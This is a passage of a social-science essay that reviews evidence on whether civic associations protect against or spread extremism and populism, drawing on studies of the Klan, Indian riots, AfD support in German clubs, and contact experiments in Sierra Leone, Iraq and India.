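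Ang and Chinoy followed individual men in their study of the Klan, which makes it easier to see who changed. In 1917 the United States used a lottery to set the order in which it would draft men into the army. Men with early numbers were more likely to serve than men from the same district with late numbers, but the two groups were otherwise similar. Ang and Chinoy traced 7.4 million white men from the draft records and looked for them in Klan rosters.

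Among men who had not served, 0.18 percent appeared in the rosters. Military service raised the chance of appearing by about 0.3 percentage points, which more than doubled it. Computer matching of old records produces errors, and one correction for them suggests that the true increase was between 50 and 100 percent. The rosters are also far from complete, so the proportional increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

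Ang and Chinoy then checked whether army service had made men more likely to join organisations in general. They searched the surviving membership records of several other organisations, including the Freemasons and the Knights of Pythias, and found no significant effect of the draft on membership. Some of these records covered only one state, so they could have missed a small effect. Still, army service seems to have made the Klan in particular more attractive, perhaps because its slogans about "Americanism" closely resembled the government's wartime propaganda.

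This matters for German veterans' leagues because the war itself may have changed the men before they joined. The German study controlled for the share of veterans in each town, but not for what they had experienced.

Ideas also spread from veterans to people around them. Men who lived at the same address as a conscript were more likely to join the Klan. Streets where the draft lottery took more men later had more Klansmen, including some who had never been subject to the draft. Many of these contacts must have happened at home or on the street, without a club, much as Koshar described in Marburg.

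### Hindus and Muslims in the same associations

The Klan is the only group in these cases that people were clearly free to join and leave, and it existed to promote hatred. The cases therefore don't show whether ordinary associations can protect people when they bring together members of hostile groups. The German study couldn't test this either, because it had no membership lists.

The best-known evidence comes from India. In *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002), the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney asked why Hindu-Muslim riots recur in some cities but rarely happen in others. Eight cities with about 18 percent of India's urban population accounted for nearly half of all deaths in such violence between 1950 and 1995. Varshney compared three violent cities with three peaceful ones that had similar proportions of Muslims.

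Aligarh, in the north, had frequent riots, and Calicut, in the south, had none in this period. In Calicut, Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same trade unions, business groups and reading clubs. About 90 percent of families there said their children played with children of the other religion, compared with 42 percent in Aligarh.

Varshney thinks friendships between neighbours are enough to keep the peace in a village, but not in a large city, where most people are strangers. In cities, associations can spread reliable news, stop rumours and pressure politicians who would gain from a riot. Traders who depend on partners of the other religion also have a reason to keep the shops open. When tensions rose in Calicut, people who already worked together formed committees to keep the peace. In Aligarh in 1990, local newspapers printed false stories that staff at a Muslim university's hospital had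 murdered Hindu patients, and no organisation that both communities trusted was strong enough to stop the rumour.

These are bridging associations in the strict sense, since they cross the division that politicians were trying to exploit. But peace may also create mixed associations. After a riot, families often move to areas where their own group is in the majority, and business partners separate. Aligarh could have had few shared associations because it had so many riots. Varshney looked at the cities' histories to establish whether the associations or the peace came first, but with only six cities, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

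Older trade links could explain both the associations and the peace. Saumitra Jha, who also worked on the French study, found in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013) that former medieval trading ports, including Calicut, had about half as many riots as other towns from 1950 to 1995. Muslims in these ports had overseas trade links that Hindus could not easily replace, so each community had reasons to value the other. If Jha is right, founding a mixed club in Aligarh would not supply the shared interests that made Calicut's associations work.

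Paul Brass, who studied Aligarh for decades, gives more weight to the people who start riots. In *The Production of Hindu-Muslim Violence in Contemporary India* (2003), he describes networks of politicians, agitators and criminals who keep tensions alive and turn small quarrels into riots when it suits them. In his view, civic ties give little protection against such networks, especially when the police take sides.

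Steven Wilkinson helped Varshney compile the riot data but reached a different conclusion. In *Votes and Violence* (2004), he argues that Indian police can usually stop a riot if the state government orders them to, and that governments do so when they need Muslim votes. Kerala, which includes Calicut, has often had coalition governments that included a Muslim party.

This is a serious challenge to the comparison between Calicut and Aligarh, which are in different states. It is weaker against Varshney's comparison of Surat with Ahmedabad, because both cities are in Gujarat and answered to the same government. Wilkinson attributes differences within a state to how close local elections are, since politicians in a tight race have more to gain from stirring up hatred. Surat also had a deadly riot after Hindu nationalists destroyed a mosque in the northern town of Ayodhya in December 1992. Most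 of the killing took place in its new industrial slums, while the old city, where Hindus and Muslims had long done business together, stayed largely peaceful. That contrast supports Varshney because both areas had the same police force, but the slums were also poorer and full of recent migrants.

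## Clubs and far-right parties today

The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) gained more votes between 2013 and 2017 in German counties with more sports, culture and nature clubs. But in surveys of German voters, people who volunteered or campaigned were less likely to vote for the AfD. Both findings can be true, because the first compares counties rather than individual voters.

Researchers have also measured different outcomes. Populist parties claim to speak for a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, and they can be on the left or the right. Far-right parties are usually also hostile to immigrants. Opposition to democracy means wanting to end competitive elections or equal political rights. A French voter could back the left-wing populist Jean-Luc Mélenchon or the far-right Marine Le Pen and still expect to be able to vote that politician out later.

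An AfD vote in 2013 is much weaker evidence of far-right views than one in 2025, because the party has changed. It began in 2013 mainly as an anti-euro party and won 4.7 percent of the vote that year. It turned against immigration during the refugee crisis of 2015, then won 12.6 percent in 2017 and 20.8 percent in 2025. FES, a foundation close to the Social Democrats, notes that Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the party as confirmed right-wing extremist in May 2025. The AfD challenged the classification in court.

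### Movement during the lockdown

Popescu and Jugl (2024), in *Civic associations, populism, and (un-)civic behavior*, found that people in parts of Germany with many clubs cut back their movements less than others in response to Covid-19 restrictions. On 16 March 2020, the national and state governments closed schools, restaurants and many workplaces to slow the spread of the virus, and asked people to avoid unnecessary trips. If clubs teach people to cooperate for the common good, places with many clubs should have seen a larger drop in movement than other places.

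Popescu and Jugl used a count of all 553,394 non-profit associations registered in Germany in 2008. They grouped together the types of club that tended to be common in the same counties. They call the group containing sports, nature and culture clubs "bridging", and the group containing welfare, political, economic and special-interest associations "bonding". Leisure clubs, such as those for rabbit breeders and model railway enthusiasts, formed a separate group.

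These labels do not match those in the study of Weimar towns. The modern study counts a women's shelter as bonding, while veterans' leagues made up most of the bonding category in the Weimar study. If bonding groups look harmful in the 1920s and harmless in 2020, the main reason may be that the category contains different groups.

The Federal Statistical Office supplied mobile phone data on movement in all 401 counties, compared with the same time in 2019. Popescu and Jugl divided the counties into those above and below the average density of each kind of club. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed, so it doesn't matter if people in one group always moved around more.

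| Density of sports, nature and culture clubs | Change in movement after the lockdown began |
|---|---|
| Below average | −10.4 percentage points |
| Above average | −6.5 percentage points |
| Difference | 3.9 percentage points |

The drop in movement was therefore over a third smaller in counties with many of these clubs. In counties with many bonding associations, the drop was slightly larger than elsewhere. For all clubs combined, the link with movement was weak.

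The full calculation looks like this:

movement = β × (many clubs × lockdown) + county effect + week effect for each state + error

"Many clubs" and "lockdown" are each 1 or 0, so β (beta) applies only to counties with many clubs after the lockdown began. The county effect accounts for whatever stays the same in a county all year. With a separate week effect for each state, the researchers compare a Bavarian county only with other Bavarian counties in the same week, so differences between state governments cannot produce the result.

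The method assumes that movement in both groups of counties would have followed parallel paths without the lockdown. Popescu and Jugl checked the nine weeks before the lockdown and found a significant gap in only one. At least one such gap would appear by chance more than a third of the time, so this is not alarming. The result also held when they left out East Germany or the northern coast, and when they measured club density in other ways.

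However, parallel trends before the lockdown do not show that the two groups would have reacted to it in the same way. City centres lost commuters, shoppers and theatregoers, and many office workers could work at home. A rural county with many clubs and factory jobs had less travel to cut. Popescu and Jugl controlled for population density, income, education and several kinds of employment, which should account for much of this difference but perhaps not all.

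### What movement can show

Popescu and Jugl argue that breaking lockdown rules is a stronger sign of anti-establishment attitudes than a survey answer, because people risked their health to do it. They found that people in counties with many clubs used public transport and visited workplaces, shops and leisure venues more than people elsewhere. But much of this movement was legal, and some people, such as warehouse workers whose employers stayed open, had little choice. The researchers also treated every week from mid-March to December as lockdown, although the governments eased the restrictions from late April.

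The phone data include people entering a county from outside. If families from Munich spent the summer of 2020 hiking in the Alps because they could not easily go abroad, their trips would have counted as movement in the mountain counties. Leaving out the northern coast removes some holiday traffic, but not the trips to the Alps.

Popescu and Jugl found no significant difference in visits to parks, so footballers training outdoors do not seem to have caused the gap. Visits to pharmacies and grocery shops did not differ either, which suggests that the extra trips were not for necessities.

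The gap between the counties opened in March 2020, but AfD politicians called for stricter measures until April, which makes it harder to argue that the party was responsible. Popescu and Jugl reply that distrust of the government already existed. That is possible, but people who took their views on Covid from the AfD in March would have stayed at home.

Movement is therefore a reasonable, though rough, measure of how far people followed official advice, but it is a poor measure of hostility to democracy. Someone who drove to her sister's birthday party in November 2020 may have been careless or lonely, and someone who admired dictators might have wanted a much stricter lockdown.

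### Twelve-year-old club counts

The club counts were twelve years old when the pandemic began, and the official totals in *Vereinssterben oder neue Gründungsdynamik?* (Schubert and Thormann 2026) help to judge how much this matters. The number of registered associations in Germany rose by 8 percent, from about 566,000 at the end of 2008 to about 614,000 at the end of 2020. The states with the most and fewest clubs per head stayed largely the same between 2012 and 2026. In March 2026, density ranged from 5.0 clubs per 1,000 people in Bremen to 10.6 in the Saarland.

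This stability hides considerable turnover. Courts removed roughly 9,000 associations a year from the register between 2008 and 2020. Over the whole period, removals equalled nearly a fifth of the 2008 total, though some of the associations removed had formed after 2008. Growth also varied by state. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of associations rose by 20 percent in Berlin and fell by 5 percent in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, in the north-east.

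The old counts are probably good enough to sort counties into two broad groups if their errors are random, but the errors may not be random. Schubert and Thormann suspect that courts in cities keep their registers more up to date. If so, rural registers list more clubs that no longer meet, and rural counties appear to have more active clubs than they do.

The density of clubs also rises when people leave. Schubert and Thormann attribute most of the recent rise in Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state, to its shrinking population. They warn that density is only a limited measure of how active people are. A village with six clubs has a higher density with 400 residents than it had with 600, even if the same eight people now run all six clubs.

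### Evidence that the AfD entered clubs

Popescu and Jugl think that the AfD spread anti-establishment views by infiltrating clubs. They quote a leaked 2016 strategy paper in which the party's federal board wanted to track which members volunteered in associations. According to the paper, members should use club membership "discreetly but consciously for the AfD". Like the Nazi farm-policy office's order to enter every riding association, the paper doesn't show whether members did what party leaders wanted.

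The researchers also interviewed eight representatives of umbrella organisations for sports and nature clubs. The interviewees described racist remarks at matches and on outings, and one recalled a youth coach who used a club's chat group to spread conspiracy theories about masks and vaccines. By law, a club must stay neutral between parties to keep its tax benefits, and several interviewees said that some club officers wrongly think this forbids them to act against extremists.

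One interviewee compared a club to a family party where an aunt makes a racist comment and everybody falls silent. Members who have known one another for decades avoid arguing, and their silence can make such views seem acceptable. This plausibly explains how an apolitical club could help an extreme party without endorsing it. But Popescu and Jugl acknowledge that the interviews contain no example of a club that the AfD infiltrated. Umbrella organisations that run training against extremism may also notice extremism more than an ordinary club treasurer would.

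The researchers used survey data to study individual club members. In 2010 and 2016, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development asked Germans whether people should always obey the law or sometimes have good reasons to break it. Members and non-members of sports clubs gave similar answers in 2010. In 2016, passive members were more willing than non-members to justify breaking the law, and active members were the most willing.

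Popescu and Jugl take the gap between active and passive members as a sign that people picked up these views in clubs. This assumes that the two kinds of member are otherwise alike, but a man who plays football every Sunday may differ from one who only pays his dues. Popescu and Jugl accept that people who already distrusted the rules may have been keener to join. The question is also a weak test of anti-democratic attitudes, because someone who would break the law to hide a refugee from deportation would give the same answer as someone who wanted to overthrow the government.

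The election results fit their argument better. In 2013 the AfD's vote share was almost unrelated to the density of sports, nature and culture clubs. In 2017 the party did clearly better where these clubs were denser, and the pattern was similar for all three kinds. Counties with more bonding associations saw smaller AfD gains.

However, these comparisons use no control variables. The AfD is much stronger in the east, and two eastern states, Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt, have more clubs per head than the national average. The change between 2013 and 2017 could mean that the party spread through clubs, or that its new campaign against immigration appealed to voters in places that happened to have many clubs.

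The researchers also estimate that the AfD's gains account for between 17 and 25 percent of the link between clubs and movement. Even if they are right, something else explains at least three-quarters of it. The evidence that the AfD tried to use clubs is reasonable, but the evidence that this explains how people behaved in 2020 is much weaker.

### A register of AfD members in club offices

*From Sports Clubs to Ballot Boxes* (Hermes 2026) may provide better evidence on infiltration. It links AfD candidates and members to leadership positions in more than 480,000 associations, about three-quarters of those registered in Germany, between 2013 and 2025. The public abstract, for a conference in July 2026, describes the design but gives no estimates.

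Hermes compares towns where club leaders changed at different times. Suppose an AfD candidate became treasurer of a sports club in one town in 2016, and something similar happened in another town in 2022. Between those years, the first town can be compared with the second. If the AfD's vote rose more in the first town after 2016, the new treasurer may have been part of the reason. Hermes plans to examine far-right attitudes and hate crimes as well as votes.

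This improves on counting clubs because it measures whether the party was present in them. The dates could also help distinguish infiltrators from converts.

The main difficulty is that club members choose their officers, and they may elect an AfD treasurer because many of them already support the party. The party's vote in the town could then rise for the same reason. Hermes can check whether support was already growing faster in such towns before the club elected the new officer. But the period included only four national elections, which leaves few earlier results to check.

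### Association members across Europe

Europeans who work in associations are less likely to vote for populists. Boeri, Mishra and colleagues found this in *Populism and Civil Society* (2021), using survey data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 60,000 people in 17 countries. Members were 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points less likely to vote for a populist party than non-members of similar age, sex, income and education. The difference is fairly large, since these parties won 12 to 22 percent of the vote on average.

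Mass-society theory would predict this result. Boeri and colleagues suggest that associations give people an anchor and another way to be heard, so a crisis is less likely to drive them to a political outsider. The link looked stronger after the 2008 financial crisis, but the change was too uncertain to rely on.

The study counts as members only people who had worked in an organisation or association in the past year to improve things or prevent them from going wrong. That would include someone who campaigned for a pedestrian crossing, but probably not someone who only sang in a choir. About 22 percent of people in the data met this definition. The finding is therefore about something close to activism, while Popescu and Jugl's is mostly about sport and hobbies.

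Boeri and colleagues' definition of populism is debatable. They labelled 29 parties as populist using experts' ratings of thirteen features, including support for traditional values and views on multiculturalism. The label therefore partly reflects cultural conservatism, and it does not directly measure whether a party's voters want to abolish elections.

Campaigners may also differ from other people in ways that surveys don't measure. People who write to their council presumably think it might listen, and populists appeal most to those who no longer believe that. The link remained when Boeri and colleagues controlled for trust in institutions, attitudes to immigration and other opinions.

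With all the controls included, Oster's method suggests that an unmeasured factor would have to matter about 1.1 times as much as the measured ones to remove the link, which just passes the usual test. In most of the other calculations the figure was small, so a fairly weak factor would be enough. Masten and Poirier's criticism applies here too, since a factor below that 1.1 threshold could still reverse the sign of the link.

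Trade unions had little connection with populist voting. This is surprising if associations in general protect people from populism, because unions are among the largest. It suggests that what people do in an association, or what kind of people join, matters more than membership itself.

Even if associations caused the whole difference, their effect on elections would be modest. If the share of people doing this kind of work rose from 22 to 32 percent, a 2.5-point difference between members and non-members would lower the populist vote by only 0.25 points.

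### Engaged Germans in shrinking counties

German data for the 2017 election give similar results. Koeppen, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Angry together or agitated alone?*, found that civically involved people were more likely to support established parties. They classify both the AfD and the left-wing Die Linke as anti-establishment, so this result is not specific to the far right.

*Left Behind Together and Voting for Populism* (2023) uses the same national survey to study voting for the AfD, with data on 14,329 people in 394 counties. It counts people as engaged if, at least once a month, they volunteer or take part in a citizens' group, party or local government. Engaged people were less likely than others to have voted for the AfD. But in the third of counties with the worst balance of Germans moving in and out, engagement was associated with more support for the AfD than it was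 elsewhere.

The study explains this by drawing on the political scientists Colombo and Dinas, who argue that grievances spread through social networks. If the doctor's surgery closes and the young people leave, members of the village fire brigade will talk about it every week. People who stay at home may be just as angry but have fewer chances to agree with one another. This fits the amplifier view, since the same kind of engagement is associated with different votes in different places.

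The evidence is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. The link between engagement and AfD voting differed between kinds of county, but the calculation does not clearly show that engaged people in shrinking counties were more likely to vote for the AfD than their unengaged neighbours. The usual negative link may just have disappeared there. Two standard measures also give conflicting results on whether including this difference improves the model.

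The study also found that counties that lost people did not have significantly higher support for the AfD once other factors were held constant, and it found no sign that departures had made the remaining residents less engaged. These findings contradict a popular explanation for the AfD's success, that civic life declines when people leave and the lonely residents who remain turn to the far right.

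In the 2004 regional election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, the far-right Vlaams Blok was most successful in municipalities with few social organisations, according to research by Coffé and others cited by Boeri and colleagues. This is the opposite of Popescu and Jugl's result for sports clubs but resembles their result for bonding associations. Popescu and Jugl suggest that Germany's bonding associations mostly have ties to mainstream parties. Many Flemish associations had similar ties to Catholic or socialist parties.

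Local services may matter more than clubs. FES reports that the AfD's 2025 results varied with public services across Germany's 400 districts, especially broadband, childcare and schools. A village that loses its school may also lose the gym where its clubs meet. Sparse club life and AfD support could then occur together because the school closure caused both.

### Social capital and the Trump vote

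Studies of Donald Trump's election in 2016 have reached opposite conclusions about the role of social capital. Giuliano and Wacziarg, whose work Boeri and colleagues cite, found more support for Trump where social capital was low. *Golfing with Trump*, by Rodríguez-Pose, Lee and Lipp, found that counties with more social capital shifted further towards him.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies tried to explain different things. Giuliano and Wacziarg looked at the level of support for Trump, while Rodríguez-Pose and colleagues looked at how much better Trump did than Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012. For example, a county with few clubs might have given Romney 70 percent and Trump 71 percent, while one with many clubs gave Romney 45 percent and Trump 52 percent. Trump's support would be higher in the county with few clubs, but his gain over Romney would be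 larger in the one with many.

The swing is arguably the better measure of Trump's particular appeal, because most Republicans would have voted for any Republican. But it also depends on Romney's appeal. Trump did worse than Romney in Utah, where Romney had strong connections, and that result reflects Romney's appeal as much as Trump's. Neither measure shows opposition to democracy, because people in 2016 were voting for a major party's candidate in a normal election.

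Rodríguez-Pose and colleagues used an index that combines voter turnout, census responses, the number of non-profit organisations, and the number per head of venues and groups such as bowling centres, golf clubs and religious organisations. When they controlled only for income and state, each additional point on the index was associated with a swing to Trump about 0.7 percentage points larger. With all their controls, including education, race and population density, this fell to 0.2 points. The association is therefore small, and it does not reflect clubs alone, because the index also includes measures such as turnout and census responses.

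The American study's main claim is that Trump gained most where strong communities had been losing jobs and people for decades. This is close to the German finding about shrinking counties, and the pattern is more credible because it appears in two countries. But the American index divides the number of organisations by population, so a county's measured social capital can rise just because residents leave. The German study avoids this problem because it uses people's own reports of what they do.

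### How selection can produce either result

Certain kinds of people are more likely to join clubs. This selection can make clubs seem to protect people from populism or draw them towards it, even if no club changes anyone's vote. In an invented town, for example, 6 percent of people with university degrees vote for a populist party, compared with 16 percent of everyone else.

| Group | Share with degrees | Populist vote |
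|---|---|---|
| Environmental campaign | 50% | 11% |
| Whole town | 30% | 13% |
| Football club | 10% | 15% |

The campaigners appear protected and the footballers appear at risk only because different kinds of people joined each group. Researchers can easily correct for education, but they have more trouble correcting for traits they seldom measure well, such as how much someone enjoys arguing or trusts strangers.

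When people move away, a county's number of clubs per head and its AfD share can also both rise, even if nobody founds a club or changes their mind about the party. Suppose a county has 700 clubs and 100,000 voters, of whom 15 percent support the AfD. If 10,000 voters leave for the cities, and only 5 percent of them support the AfD, the county goes from 7 clubs per 1,000 voters to 7.8, and the AfD's share rises to 16.1 percent.

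Researchers could learn more by following the same people for years. If members' views began to change only after they joined a club, and more so in clubs with an AfD officer, selection would be a less likely explanation. The European survey cannot be used to track such changes because it interviews different people in each round. The German survey interviews the same people every year, but *Left Behind Together and Voting for Populism* used it only to compare different people at one time.

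### Movements that built their own groups

A party can also found new groups instead of entering existing ones. After losing the 2002 election, Viktor Orbán, the leader of Hungary's Fidesz party, asked supporters to form Civic Circles, local groups that were mostly urban and middle-class. The movement linked the right's scattered organisations, gave new meaning to national holidays and heroes, and brought people out to demonstrate.

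The circles' members do not fit the picture of lonely, poorly educated people drawn to a strongman. The circles also differ from the AfD's plan for clubs, because anyone who joined knew whom the group supported. Openly partisan groups are less useful for reaching people who disagree, but they can keep supporters active between elections.

It is hard to say how much the circles helped Fidesz win. The party lost again in 2006, four years after they began. It won by a landslide in 2010, but by then the Socialist prime minister had been recorded admitting that he had lied to voters, and the financial crisis had hit Hungary hard. The circles may have mattered mainly because they held the party's supporters together through eight years in opposition.

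We also cannot assume that members wanted to weaken democracy. In 2002 Fidesz was a conservative party that had just lost an election after governing for four years, and many of its supporters probably joined to help it win the next one. The groups they built still existed when Orbán's governments later put pressure on the courts and the press.

In Poland, readers of the right-wing weekly *Gazeta Polska* formed clubs that supported the Law and Justice party. After a plane crash near the Russian city of Smolensk killed President Lech Kaczyński in 2010, the clubs took part in regular commemorations, where many participants believed the crash had not been an accident. The clubs also sent members to Budapest to march in support of Orbán. Because the clubs began among the paper's readers, they probably did more to organise people who already agreed than to convert anyone.

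A governing party can use such groups to show that it has public support. According to Metz's *Movement Entrepreneurship of an Incumbent Party*, the biggest demonstrations in Hungary between 2010 and 2014 were pro-government marches organised by the Civil Cooperation Forum, a movement that Fidesz had indirectly created. The size of these crowds was therefore not good evidence that Hungary's civil society was healthy.

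Right-wing populists may also weaken independent associations. *Do Populists Erode Civil Society?* examines 79 countries from 1970 to 2019 and finds that where right-wing populists held more seats in parliament, associations later became less free and participation in them narrowed. Left-wing populism was only weakly linked to such changes. If populists weaken associations, some places will have both weak associations and many populist voters, even if the weakness of associations did not help populists gain power. However, the scores for associations come from V-Dem's experts, who may rate a country's associations more harshly once they dislike its government.

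Despite its networks, Fidesz lost office in 2026 to the Tisza party, which had organised its own supporters into local groups called Tisza islands. In *Stefania Kapronczay*, an interview by Gultasli, a Hungarian civil-liberties campaigner discusses how to rebuild democracy under the new government.

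## Field experiments that built local groups or mixed their members

Randomised trials avoid the selection problem in surveys of association members, because chance decides who gets a new group or a mixed team. They also test the kind of deliberate change that a government or charity would have to make to revive civic life. This matters because a group that outsiders set up may not work like one that people started themselves.

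### A committee, a bank account and $4,667

After Sierra Leone's civil war ended in 2002, the government ran a World Bank-funded village development programme called GoBifo ("Move Forward" in the Krio language). *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) evaluated it in 236 poor villages. A computer picked 118 at random to take part, and the other 118 served as a comparison.

Each village received $4,667 in grants, or about $100 per household, in a country where the average income in 2001 was $140 per person. Villagers had to form a development committee, open a bank account and choose projects together, such as latrines or a communal farm. The programme pushed for women and people under 35 to take leading roles, and one of the three signatories to the bank account had to be a woman. A facilitator spent about a day a week in each village, for a total of six months over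 three and a half years.

This comes close to a direct test of Tocqueville's claim that people who run small ventures together find bigger ones easier. Casey and colleagues did not trust surveys alone to measure such a change, so they also gave all 236 villages real decisions to make when the programme ended in 2009.

Each village received six vouchers for a building-supply store. Each voucher was worth about $17, but only if the villagers added $33 of their own. A village that raised $200 could buy $300 of materials and even resell them at a profit, so unused vouchers were a sign that people had trouble raising money together. The researchers also offered each village a gift of batteries or salt, then stepped back and recorded who spoke while the villagers chose.

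| | Comparison villages | GoBifo villages |
|---|---|---|
| Had a development committee | 46% | 86% |
| Had a community bank account | 8% | 79% |
| Had a working latrine | 46% | 67% |
| Used any of the vouchers | 54% | 52% |
| Women who spoke about the gift (average) | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Held a vote on the gift | 10% | 17% |

The first three differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the last three could be. The programme gave villages committees and latrines but did not make them better at raising money for something new. GoBifo villages were also 23 percentage points more likely to have a communal farm, but their residents were no more likely to have worked on one.

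An index of 155 measures of cooperation, participation and trust was 0.028 standard deviations higher in the GoBifo villages, compared with 0.298 for an index of project set-up, public facilities and economic activity. The margin of error on the first figure runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, so the trial rules out even a moderate average improvement.

With so many measures, the researchers could easily have found a few that supported almost any conclusion, so they wrote down their hypotheses and methods before they analysed the results. For collective action, seven of 62 differences were statistically significant, three in the programme's favour and four against it.

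Two smaller indexes came closest to measuring support for democracy. Participation in local government was 0.09 standard deviations higher in GoBifo villages, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Attitudes to women, other ethnic groups, corruption and violence hardly differed.

The results were probably disappointing partly because the programme did not challenge the chiefs, who controlled the new committees as much as they controlled similar bodies elsewhere. This fits the earlier finding that powerful chiefs in Sierra Leone tend to capture local groups. Nearly half of the comparison villages also had a committee already, because aid organisations had introduced them during the war. The trial is therefore better evidence about adding committees where people already know them than about introducing associations for the first time.

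### Eleven years after the launch

Critics replied that institutions change slowly and that four years was too short. When research teams returned to all 236 villages in 2016, the index of cooperation, participation and trust was 0.066 standard deviations higher in GoBifo villages (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Run Effects of Aid*). This difference was statistically significant but still very small, and not clearly different from the earlier figure.

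Some of the gain was left over from the programme itself. GoBifo villages still had more development committees and communal farms, which were two of the largest differences in collective action, though the gap in committees had shrunk from 40 percentage points to 17.

The result for associations is more encouraging. Eight of the nine kinds of group the researchers asked about, including savings groups and parent-teacher associations, seemed stronger in GoBifo villages, and the index for groups and networks was 0.15 standard deviations higher. But the information came from village leaders, because the researchers could not afford to interview households again. Sixty of the GoBifo villages had received further grants after 2010, so the difference was not purely a lasting effect of the first programme.

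When the researchers watched what people did, they again found almost no difference (0.009 standard deviations). This time they invited villages to compete for one of 20 grants of $2,500 and observed how each village chose people to write its proposal. About 98 percent of villages entered, so GoBifo could hardly have raised that share, but it also did not improve the proposals.

The 2014 Ebola epidemic tested the villages, because the government asked communities to pass by-laws, report suspected cases and spread information. In the comparison villages, 66 percent had set up an Ebola task force and 91 percent had passed by-laws. The shares in GoBifo villages were about 8 and 4 percentage points higher, respectively, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of measures.

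The closest evidence from these trials on how groups behave in an emergency comes from the Ebola outbreak. It is still a poor guide to how they would respond to an attack on democracy, because the villagers were doing what their government asked, while people facing an authoritarian takeover may have to disobey theirs.

Before analysing the 2016 data, the researchers asked 126 experts to predict the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected the programme to improve institutions by about 0.25 standard deviations, nearly four times the actual figure. Eleven of the 23 academics predicted an effect of exactly zero. People who run such programmes may therefore be too hopeful about what a new committee can change.

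### Christians and Muslims in one football team

Another approach is to change who belongs to existing groups. When the Islamic State (ISIS) captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, about 100,000 Christians fled to Iraqi Kurdistan, and many believed their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) organised football leagues for displaced Christians in two northern cities.

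Forty-two of the area's roughly 45 Christian amateur teams took part. Mousa randomly assigned each team three extra players for a two-month season, either Muslims or fellow Christians. The Muslims had also fled ISIS and made up about a quarter of each mixed team. In effect, she turned some bonding groups into bridging ones. She had data on between 183 and 459 Christian players, depending on the outcome measured.

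| What the Christian players did | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Trained with Muslims at least weekly, six months later | +49 points |
| Voted for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize | +26 points |
| Agreed to join a mixed team next season | +13 points |
| Used a voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable change |
| Attended a mixed dinner and dance | No detectable change |

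The training figure is the largest and the easiest to explain, because many men may simply have kept playing with the same teammates. Mousa points out that 15 percent of the mixed teams later recruited other Muslims, which shows some wider change but cannot account for most of the 49 points. The sportsmanship vote is better evidence of wider change because the player had to be on another team, though still in the league.

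The restaurant was a 40-minute drive away in a city that ISIS had held, so a man might have become friendlier to Muslims and still not have gone. But the trip cannot be the whole explanation, because the survey required no travel, and players with Muslim teammates were still no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and no less likely to blame Muslims for Christians' suffering. They did agree more that dividing Iraqis by religion and ethnicity is arbitrary, so their view of the country seems to have been easier to change than their view of Muslims living near them.

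Players on mixed teams that reached the final also became more tolerant of Muslim strangers. Winning together could explain this change, but Mousa did not assign success at random and treats the result as exploratory.

### Playing with other castes and against them

In *Types of Contact* (2019), the economist Matt Lowe studied 1,261 young men from different castes in India, where caste still shapes whom many people befriend and marry. He randomly assigned them to month-long cricket leagues or to a comparison group. Some players joined single-caste teams and others joined mixed teams. He also randomized how many of their opponents came from other castes, so he could separate the effect of playing alongside men from other castes from the effect of playing against them.

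Men with more teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines. When they voted on who should receive cricket rewards, they favoured their own caste 33 percent less. They also traded more with other castes in an exercise with real goods. Having more opponents from other castes had no such benefits and sometimes did harm. These outcomes mostly concern men the players could meet locally, so they are weaker evidence about how players would treat other castes in general.

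Mousa found less evidence that competition does harm. Matches between mixed and all-Christian teams had no more yellow and red cards than other matches, and the men on all-Christian teams did not become more prejudiced. Her result may differ because the leagues in Iraq were set up to build community, or because she compared whole teams rather than varying each man's opponents.

The distinction matters when interpreting counts of clubs. If Weimar's separate workers' and middle-class gymnastics clubs met at a tournament, they met as rivals, so frequent tournaments would not show that sport was bringing the classes together.

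### What the newer evidence adds

The football and cricket trials are among the more hopeful results. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe 2025) combined 41 experiments whose researchers had registered their main outcomes in advance. Contact between groups improved those outcomes by about 0.1 standard deviations on average. If attitudes follow a bell curve, this would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The experiments had nearly 40,000 participants, and about half were in the Global South (Phillips 2026, *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, an interview with Lowe).

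Clochard, in *Reducing Prejudice*, found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations across 61 papers, three times as large as Lowe's. But he also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. Lowe's smaller figure is probably the better guide, because researchers who register an outcome in advance cannot quietly replace it with one that looks better.

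Lowe also found that, as in Iraq, contact changed how people treated those they had met more than how they treated the other group as a whole. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact works best when people cooperate as equals towards a common goal with the support of authorities. In Lowe's analysis, face-to-face programmes that met all these conditions did no better than the rest. Organisers therefore cannot rely on Allport's conditions to predict which mixed clubs will work.

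Combining contact with lessons in empathy may backfire. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration* reports that a trial with refugees and local people in Lebanon had its most negative outcomes where organisers combined the two. Empathy lessons alone looked promising. The researchers suspect that Lebanese participants felt threatened when asked to empathise with refugees during the meetings.

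Friendlier relations could also make people less ready to fight for their rights. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* combines 98 studies of disadvantaged groups and finds that members who had more contact with other groups reported slightly less injustice and took slightly less collective action. The correlation with collective action was −0.06, which would account for less than half a percent of the variation between people. The link may not be causal, and the findings varied widely between studies. Still, it is a reason to treat tolerance and the ability to resist as separate things.

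### Why tolerance is not resistance

A Christian footballer who votes for a Muslim to win a prize has become more tolerant in at least one respect, but he might still support a party that promised to cancel elections. Mousa's main outcomes do not include attitudes to democracy, and the closest measures in the Sierra Leone trial were its indexes of participation and social attitudes.

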